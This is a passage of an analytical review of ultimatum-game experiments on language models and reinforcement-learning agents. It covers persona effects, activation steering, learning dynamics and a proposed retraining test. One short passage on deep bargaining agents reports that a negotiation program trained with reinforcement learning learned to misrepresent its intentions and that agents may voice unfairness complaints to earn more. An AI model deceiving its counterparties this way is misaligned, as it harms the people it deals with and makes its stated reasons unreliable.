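However, the probe probably did not find altruism. The model accepted high offers and refused low ones, so the activations behind the two labels also differed in the size of the offer. The direction might represent a large offer or the decision to accept, and steering along either would move the threshold. A threshold of 60 makes altruism even less likely, because a model that refuses 55 tokens out of 100 is turning down the larger share, which no envy weight allows. A better probe would use only offers near the threshold, where the model sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same amount.

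Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by finding their direction in a different game. They had Llama-3.1-8B divide $100 as a dictator, using two prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent with the generous prompt and 22.1 percent with the selfish one. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler components called features, to find which features differed consistently between the two prompts. They combined the differences in 655 features into a single direction for each layer of the model.

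Next, they removed the persona and asked the model, as a responder, for the minimum offer it would accept. They steered it toward generosity in some trials and toward selfishness in others. Their account implies that generous steering raised the minimum and selfish steering lowered it. They show a shift in the distribution of answers but don't give an average minimum, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the changes that Fan and colleagues produced.

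The direction also had large effects in other games. In a trust game, where one player sends money that is tripled before it reaches a second player, who may return some of it, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with generous steering and 2.8 percent with selfish steering. This suggests the model uses some of the same internal features in several kinds of social decision.

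Generous steering may simply make the model name larger amounts of money. In most of the games, a higher number meant a more generous offer or, for the responder, a higher minimum acceptable offer. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with three arithmetic puzzles, and steering barely changed the answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which steering may shift less easily than a choice about how to divide $100. Steering also seems to have affected decisions about saving and risky investments, where there was nobody to be generous to.

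A stronger test would reverse the question and ask for the largest amount the proposer may keep before the responder refuses. If generous steering raises the minimum acceptable offer from $20 to $40, it should lower the maximum the proposer may keep from $80 to $60. If both numbers rise, the steering is mostly making the responder give larger numbers.

### Whether refusing counts as prosocial

Fan and colleagues pushed their model towards "altruism" to make it accept smaller offers, while Zhang and colleagues pushed theirs towards "generosity" and apparently made it demand more. The two studies used different models and methods, but the researchers also disagree about what a kind responder does.

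| Researchers | What a refusal of 20 percent counts as |
|---|---|
| Ferraz and colleagues | Not prosocial |
| Fan and colleagues | Low altruism |
| Zhang and colleagues | More prosocial than accepting |
| Kitadai and colleagues | Sensitive to fairness |
| Yadav and colleagues | In character for a fair or greedy responder |

Accepting and refusing a low offer can both be defended. Accepting 20 out of 100 gives the proposer 80, and refusing destroys the whole sum, so acceptance is kinder to the proposer, the only other person affected. Hilbig and Thielmann scored acceptance as the kinder choice. But refusing prevents an unequal outcome, people who punish greedy offers may encourage better treatment of others, and a responder who accepts everything is easy to exploit.

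The disagreement arises because altruism and a dislike of inequality lead to the same behaviour in a dictator game and to opposite behaviour in a responder. To see this, suppose a responder with envy weight α also puts a weight *w* on the proposer's payoff. If *s* is the responder's share, accepting is worth:

*s* + *w*(1 − *s*) − α(1 − 2*s*)

Refusing is still worth zero. The responder therefore refuses when:

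*s* < (α − *w*)/(1 − *w* + 2α)

A higher envy weight α raises this threshold, and more concern for the proposer, *w*, lowers it. If *w* is at least α, the responder accepts every positive offer.

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the altruistic persona lowered the threshold from about 30 to 10 percent, or possibly further. If *w* stayed at 0, a drop to 10 percent means that α fell from 0.75 to 0.125, so the persona reduced the model's aversion to inequality. But α could also have stayed at 0.75 while *w* rose from 0 to about 0.56, which would mean the persona increased the weight the model gives to the other player's payoff. Both changes produce the same threshold, so refusals alone cannot distinguish them. The second explanation becomes more likely if the same persona also makes the model give away more as a dictator.

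The model that Zhang and colleagues tested may have interpreted "generous" in yet another way, as dividing the money almost equally. As a dictator, it gave away 46.4 percent without a persona and 49.1 percent with the generous one. Under strong generous steering, its offers clustered around half, and some of the features behind the steering direction also promoted words such as "split", "half" and "equal". A direction that favours equal splits would naturally raise the responder's minimum as well. Generosity in this study is therefore closer to fairness than to the selflessness that Fan and colleagues put in their persona.

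Acceptance rates at each offer are a better basis for combining these studies than their labels. The studies define "prosocial" differently, so averaging those scores would treat a model that accepts every offer the same as a model that demands half.

### A missing preference or an overridden default

If a model's rejection threshold moves from 40 to 10 when the examples in the prompt change, the model may have no fixed response to unfair offers. On this reading, it infers what kind of text it is continuing and produces a fitting answer, such as accepting an unfair offer when the prompt suggests an altruistic character and refusing when it suggests a fair one. An ordinary prompt would also suggest a character, so there would be no true threshold independent of the prompt.

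Alternatively, the model may have a default that instructions override. An actor who would normally refuse $20 can play a miser who accepts $1, but this doesn't show that the actor has no preferences. Most of these experiments tell the model directly to behave in character. Ferraz and colleagues, for example, ask for answers that reflect the assigned personality, so a model that kept its usual threshold would be disobeying the prompt. Following such an instruction is therefore weak evidence that the model has no default.

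The evidence is mixed. Changing only the players' titles strongly affected the largest model that Aher and colleagues tested. A title is not an instruction to care less about fairness, so this result favours the first reading, although that model was predicting how a character would behave. The default threshold of Llama-3.3-70B also differed greatly between the prompts used by Fan and colleagues and those used by Araujo and Uhlig. However, the five models that accepted €8 from every personality evidently had some tendency that the prompts did not overcome, though it may have been only a bias towards choosing "accept".

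Comparing relevant and irrelevant personas would distinguish between the two readings. The tester first measures one model's threshold with, say, ten neutral wordings of the same one-shot game. The tester then adds ten personas that have no bearing on fairness, such as a person who collects stamps, lives on the third floor or prefers tea to coffee. Finally, the tester adds personas that do bear on it, such as a greedy person or one who hates being cheated.

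Suppose the lowest offer the model accepts stays between $22 and $28 across neutral wordings and irrelevant personas, but moves to $5 for the selfless character and $45 for the one who hates being cheated. That would be good evidence of a default that relevant instructions override. If the threshold is instead $10 for a stamp collector and $40 for a tea drinker, the supposed default is only the model's answer to one particular prompt. The irrelevant personas need to be chosen carefully, because a seemingly irrelevant detail can suggest wealth, age or nationality, and people's thresholds may differ with these traits.

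For comparison, researchers could run the same test on people, first asking participants how they would respond and then asking them to answer as a greedy or selfless stranger. People's thresholds would probably move a long way too. A model would look less settled than people only if its thresholds moved much further or moved for irrelevant reasons.

A tester can also give the model a selfless persona, then tell it to drop the character and decide for itself before it sees any offer. If the model was only acting, its minimum acceptable offer would return to roughly the original level. If a model that normally rejects offers below $25 still accepts $5, the persona has influenced more than its acting, although this may simply be because the description remains in the text it is reading. Replacing the persona with an equally long description of a selfless neighbour, whom the model is never asked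 to play, would show how much of the effect comes from the words alone.

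## Responders trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning responder has no persona prompt and has usually not been trained on text about fairness. Rejecting an offer forfeits some of the reward it was trained on, so if it rejects anyway, the cause must be the reward, the games used in training, or how far its training has progressed.

### Learning to accept

If the sum is 1 and the offer is *x*, the responder earns *x* by accepting and 0 by refusing. A responder rewarded only with its own one-shot payoff should learn to accept every positive offer, as in the earlier Q-learning example.

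Coletta and colleagues trained a responder by reinforcement learning to compare with their imitations of GPT-4. They trained a proposer alongside it, and each agent's reward was the money it earned. The proposer learned to make unfair offers, and the responder accepted any split.

How quickly refusals disappear depends on the learning method. Suppose a Q-learning agent's estimates for an offer of 5 percent start at 0.8 for refusing and 0.1 for accepting, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Each refusal earns nothing, so it reduces the estimate for refusing by a tenth. After 27 refusals, that estimate is below 0.05, the true value of accepting, and the agent then refuses only when it explores.

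Other agents keep no such estimates and adjust the probability of each action directly, a method called policy gradient. With two actions, a single score θ is enough to describe the policy. The probability of accepting is:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

This is the two-action form of the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The expected reward is *xp*, and training raises θ in proportion to the slope of that reward:

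d(*xp*)/dθ = *x* · *p*(1 − *p*)

For the same *p*, the push towards accepting is therefore ten times weaker for an offer of 5 percent than for one of 50 percent. It also nearly vanishes when *p* is close to zero, because a responder that almost never accepts almost never receives the reward for accepting. The table gives the approximate number of offers needed for acceptance to reach 90 percent, with η at 0.1.

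| Initial acceptance rate | Offers of 50% | Offers of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 270 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 530 | 5,300 |
| 1% | 2,400 | 24,000 |

These figures count only offers of 5 percent. If one game in a hundred has such an offer, 24,000 of them take 2.4 million games. After the first 100,000 games, the acceptance rate would have risen from 1 percent to only about 1.05 percent. Someone who tested the responder then could easily conclude that it had a stable dislike of low offers.

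The calculation assumes that the agent learns about each offer separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all offers, so practice with offers of 50 percent could make it more willing to accept offers of 5 percent. But it could also learn a sharp boundary between them if its training rewarded that.

### When low offers become rare

*Learning to Be Imperfect* analyses the same weakness in a whole population of learners. In its simplest version, proposers choose between a high offer, which gives each player 2, and a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. Responders always accept the high offer. If *h* is the share of proposers who make the high offer and *p* is the share of responders who would accept the low one, then *p* grows at the rate:

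*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)

The last factor is how often proposers make the low offer. The rarer it is, the weaker the pressure on responders to accept it. The high offer earns proposers more as long as more than a third of responders would refuse the low one. Proposers can therefore learn to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them, after which responders have little reason to change.

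A few low offers will always occur by mistake, and these slowly push responders towards accepting. The economists therefore added noise, meaning players who learn a strategy suited to some other game. Noise among proposers keeps low offers coming, and noise among responders keeps reintroducing refusals. If responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, there is a stable outcome in which nearly all proposers make the high offer and between 41 and 50 percent of responders would refuse the low one.

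In the larger version, with 40 units to divide, the usual offer settled at 7 when both sides were equally noisy. It settled at 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, and at 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times as noisy as responders. The economists argue that responders should be the noisier side, because players take less care when little is at stake, and a responder facing a tiny offer has little to lose.

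The exact numbers depend on the form of the noise. If the low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, proposers would still make it even if half of all responders refused, and the fair outcome would collapse. But the general mechanism helps interpret trained agents. Many responders in the stable outcome would refuse a low offer but almost never receive one, so a tester has to send them low offers to observe refusals, as Bin Tareaf did with language models.

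Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, reached a similar result with individual learners. The proposer demanded between 1 and 9 out of 10, and the responder chose the largest demand it would accept. After each round, each player added its payoff to a running total for the choice it had just made, and it picked each choice with probability proportional to that choice's total. A successful demand of 5 added 5 to the proposer's total, while accepting a demand of 9 added only 1 to the responder's.

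In one version, any choice whose probability fell below 1 percent was permanently removed. After 100,000 rounds, the proposer's most common demand was 9, the textbook prediction, in only 5 of 100 runs. In one run, the proposer settled on demanding 7 after 2,090 rounds. From then on, a responder willing to accept 9 earned as much as one that would refuse anything above 7, so the rewards did not favor either strategy.

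In another version, players experimented slightly and gradually forgot old rewards. After 100,000 rounds, 80 of 100 runs had 8 as the most common demand, and another 12 had 9. Roth and Erev continued five runs to a million rounds, and all five reached 9. The refusals that had kept demands down resulted from slow learning, although they could look permanent for a very long time.

Both groups also tested their theory on the best-shot game, in which two players contribute to a public good and only the larger contribution counts. The first player can contribute nothing and earn $3.70, leaving the second with at most 42 cents. If the second player also contributes nothing, both get zero, much as when a responder rejects an ultimatum offer. People who knew both players' payoffs mostly reached the unequal outcome within ten rounds, and Roth and Erev's learners also moved towards it quickly.

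The learning theory can explain the difference between the two games. In the simplified ultimatum game, low offers are unprofitable if a third of responders reject them, whereas in the simplified best-shot game, about 89 percent of second players would have to refuse before the first player did better by contributing. This is good evidence that learning influences what people do in these games. It does not rule out a fairness preference, because people may find free riding less insulting than a low offer.

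### Refusing as an investment

A payoff-maximising responder can end up refusing because it learns slowly, but also because refusing can be the better choice when the same players meet repeatedly. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learning agents played each other repeatedly, taking turns as proposer and responder. Neither agent received a reward for fairness.

Each agent had two tables of estimates, one for each role. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as its acceptance threshold. The tables had nine rows, one for each combination of offer and threshold in the previous round, so an agent could respond to what had just happened. In 1 percent of rounds it explored by choosing at random. After each round it updated the estimate it had used:

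new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Setting γ to 0 gives the one-shot update. A high learning rate η makes the influence of older experience fade quickly.

With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, most pairs settled on fair play, offering half and demanding half. Nearly all the rest settled on offering and accepting 0.3. When γ fell to 0.1, the agents gave little weight to future rewards, and fair play disappeared as they settled on 0.3. When γ stayed at 0.9 but η rose to 0.9, the agents forgot past experience too quickly to maintain a stable pattern.

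The agents learned in two stages. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they dropped combinations that produced no deal. In the second stage, a responder receiving 0.3 sometimes raised its threshold to 0.5. If the proposer then raised its offer, both agents kept earning and the fair pattern lasted; otherwise, the responder returned to accepting 0.3. Once a pair had settled on either pattern, occasional exploration rarely changed it.

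A short calculation explains why the discount factor matters. Suppose the roles are fixed, which gave similar results, and a single refusal makes the proposer switch from 0.3 to 0.5 permanently. The discounted rewards are:

accept 0.3 in every round: 0.3/(1 − γ)

refuse once, then accept 0.5 in every round: 0.5γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing gives a higher total than accepting if 0.5γ is more than 0.3, so γ must exceed 0.6. When γ is 0.9, accepting gives a total of 3 and refusing gives 4.5. When γ is 0.1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.06. If the proposer gives in only after several refusals, an agent with a γ of 0.9 still does better by refusing, provided it needs to refuse no more than four times.

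The simulations fit this rough rule well. Zheng and colleagues found the fair and the lopsided outcome about equally common when γ was 0.6 and η was 0.12. They also varied the low offer with γ at 0.9. Nearly all play was fair when the low offer was 0.1, which a responder loses little by refusing. About half of play was fair when the low offer was 0.45, where the rule's threshold for γ is exactly 0.9.

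Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising accumulated reward is enough to produce fairness, without reputation, empathy or other outside factors. This is true of their repeated game, but it does not explain why people refuse a stranger's offer in a game they play once. The simulated refusals are strategic, because each one gives up 0.3 now for a chance of an extra 0.2 in every later round. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so γ, the weight on future rewards, has no effect.

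The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes a second Q-learning experiment, in which agents on a grid raised, lowered or kept their offers and thresholds. Fairness again increased when agents valued past experience and future rewards. The review acknowledges that behavioural experiments have hardly tested these learning rules directly, and that other learning models might reproduce the same behaviour.

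### Learned fairness and rewarded fairness

A designer can also put fairness into the reward. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave each agent one table for its own payoff and another for fairness. The agent earned a fairness reward *r* whenever both players ended a round with equal payoffs. It then chose actions by a weighted sum:

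combined estimate = (1 − ω) × payoff estimate + ω × fairness estimate

The weight ω runs from 0, which leaves only money, to 1, which leaves only fairness. The fairness reward also applies after a refusal, because 0 and 0 are equal payoffs. Refusing a low offer therefore earns something immediately. For an offer of 0.3, and ignoring later rounds, the weighted rewards are:

accept: (1 − ω) × 0.3

refuse: ω × *r*

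With *r* at 0.2, refusing an offer of 0.3 earns more reward than accepting it once ω exceeds 0.6. Because its designers have effectively rewarded refusal, a responder above that weight would learn to refuse the offer even in a one-shot game.

This calculation helps explain the paper's most surprising result. Most responders demanded half at ω = 0.2 and again at 0.8, but at 0.5 most accepted 0.3, even though proposers by then always aimed to offer half. Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at 0.5 as forgiving.

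Responders probably refuse low offers for different reasons at the lowest and highest fairness weights. At 0.2, refusing an offer of 0.3 earns 0.04 immediately and accepting it earns 0.24, so refusing makes sense only as a way to get better offers later. At 0.5, proposers offer half because of their own fairness reward, so responders have little to gain from threatening to refuse, and accepting an occasional low offer earns 0.15, compared with 0.10 for refusing. At 0.8, refusing earns more immediately, 0.16 compared with 0.06 for accepting. At the two higher weights, low offers arise only through exploration, about once in 300 rounds, so responders learn about them slowly.

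At ω = 1, responders chose all three thresholds about equally often, including 0.8, which made them refuse an equal split. Whether they accepted or refused it, both players ended up with equal amounts, so responders earned the same reward for sharing the money as for destroying it.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the proposer could observe. In the original set-up, it saw the responder's previous threshold, which is more than a real proposer learns from a single acceptance or refusal. In the revised version, it saw only its own previous offer and learned only from the money it earned. When the responder had no fairness reward either, both players settled on the low offer. Increasing the responder's fairness reward restored fair play, so the reward clearly produces the fairness in this version. In the 2024 model, which had no fairness reward, the agents learned fair play because it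 earned them more over many rounds.

A more natural way to reward fairness is to use the Fehr-Schmidt utility in place of money. For a responder with envy weight α and an offered share *s* below one half, the policy gradient is then:

(*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)) · *p*(1 − *p*)

With α at 0.5, training pushes the responder to reject an offer of 20 percent, even in a one-shot game. This push is one-fifth as strong at 24 percent and disappears at 25 percent, the theoretical threshold. Learning will therefore be slowest for offers near the threshold, and testing the responder too early will show a gradual cutoff.

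Offers above half distinguish the two rewards, because a Fehr-Schmidt responder never refuses them. Under the equal-payoff reward with ω at 0.8 and *r* at 0.5, accepting an offer of 80 percent earns 0.16 and refusing it earns 0.40, so the responder learns to refuse.

### Deep networks and language models

Tables become impractical when offers can take any value or the players bargain over several things at once. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks for such games, one to make offers and one to decide when to accept. The networks played against opponents that conceded on a fixed schedule, opponents that copied their partner's concessions, and each other.

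Against opponents that reacted to them, the networks sometimes made non-credible threats and got fairer deals. But these were alternating-offer games, where a refusal could lead to a better proposal, so Chang's result supports the strategic explanation more than a fairness preference.

Chang also mentions earlier work in which Mike Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to negotiate in written English. The program learned to misrepresent its intentions. An agent trained on bargaining payoffs may similarly learn to call an offer unfair because complaining earns it more money, so its stated reasons are poor evidence of why it refuses.

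The policy-gradient formula also applies to fine-tuning a language model on its own bargaining payoff. If the model answers with one word, *p* is its probability of writing ACCEPT. Unlike a new agent, the model starts with tendencies learned from its training text. If it accepts an offer of 5 percent only 1 percent of the time, the first rounds of fine-tuning will barely change that rate.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and this can preserve refusals permanently. In the standard form of the penalty, with strength κ, the best policy satisfies:

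odds of accepting = original odds × e^(*x*/κ)

Suppose the model originally accepts any offer 20 percent of the time and κ is 0.1. Once training has converged, it accepts an even split 97 percent of the time, but an offer of 5 percent only 29 percent of the time. The remaining refusals of small offers come from the original model, and training doesn't remove them because the reward for accepting is too small to outweigh the penalty.

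### The freeze-and-retrain test

A trained responder that refuses 20 percent in a single game with a stranger might be using a strategy from repeated play, might not have finished learning, or might have a disposition that further training would not remove. The following test helps separate these explanations:

1. Train the responder in repeated games with the same proposer, with γ at 0.9. Make sure that it meets every size of offer often, and record how often.
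2. Freeze the policy by switching off learning and exploration. Give separate copies a single offer each, from 5 to 50 percent, from an unknown proposer.
3. Resume training with γ at zero and a new proposer in every game. Draw the offers from a fixed schedule, so that refusing cannot improve them.
4. Count how many offers of each size it takes before the responder refuses less than 5 percent of them.

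The second step cannot settle the question because freezing removes only the responder's ability to learn. A policy that learned to refuse because refusing raised later offers will keep refusing when there are no later offers, unless one of its inputs indicates that there are none. The agents in the 2024 model cannot even act in a first meeting unless the tester supplies a previous round, because they use that round to look up their choice in a table. The responder will probably demand half if both players chose half in the supplied round, but it may accept 0.3 if both chose 0.3.

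The best design therefore marks single games with a signal and uses two groups of responders. One group trains only on repeated games, while the other also trains on single games. If only the first group refuses offers in the frozen test, its members were probably applying a strategy from repeated games to a situation they had never met. If the second group also refuses after extensive training on single games, strategy is a weaker explanation.

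The retraining time in the fourth step means little without a comparison. A Q-learning responder with γ = 0.9 that expects half of the sum in every round may value demanding half at about 5. Once γ is set to zero and strangers offer 0.3, that estimate falls below 0.3 after 27 refusals. A policy-gradient responder that behaved identically before retraining could keep refusing for thousands of offers, so the difference would come from the algorithm, not from the strength of any preference.

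The tester can compare the original responder with a second one that uses the same learning method but is trained only to copy the frozen responder's answers to single offers. Both then go through the retraining. If the original takes much longer to stop refusing, its training has made the refusals harder to remove. If both stop equally quickly, the only lasting effect of repeated play is on the probabilities of refusal at the start of retraining.

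The tester also needs a responder trained with γ at zero from the beginning. This responder never had a strategic reason to refuse, so any refusals must have another cause, such as insufficient training.

| Explanation | Responder trained with γ at zero throughout | Retraining with γ at zero | Best further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Accepts low offers | Refusals fade | Practice with clearly marked single games removes them |
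| Undertraining | Also refuses, mainly small or rare offers | Refusals fade, more slowly for smaller offers | More low offers in the original training remove them |
| Lasting disposition | Depends on its source | Refusals level off above zero | They remain after many more low offers |

Refusals would fade whether they came from strategy or undertraining, so the second column is needed to tell the two apart. Both can also occur together. A responder may learn to refuse for strategic reasons, get better offers as a result, and then meet low offers too rarely to discover that refusing no longer benefits it.

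Refusals that persist through retraining can have causes other than a fairness preference. The equal-payoff reward, the Fehr-Schmidt reward and the penalty for departing from an original model would each make refusals last. Roth and Erev's rule that deletes unlikely choices would also make them last, because a responder that has lost the option of accepting can never relearn it. The tester should check that the responder still accepts sometimes, then repeat the retraining with only the responder's own payoff as the reward and no penalty. If the refusals disappear, the removed terms were sustaining them.

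The private impunity game is a useful addition when the reward includes fairness, because neither fairness reward gives the responder a reason to refuse in that game. The frozen responder may never have played it, so the tester should let the responder learn the new payoffs before interpreting its choices.

All of these comparisons need many training runs. In the 2024 model, some pairs with identical settings settled on fair play and others on the lopsided outcome, depending on early chance events. Testing one trained responder a thousand times would show only which outcome that pair reached. With 100 separately trained responders, a tester can report how many refuse in the frozen test and how long each takes to stop.
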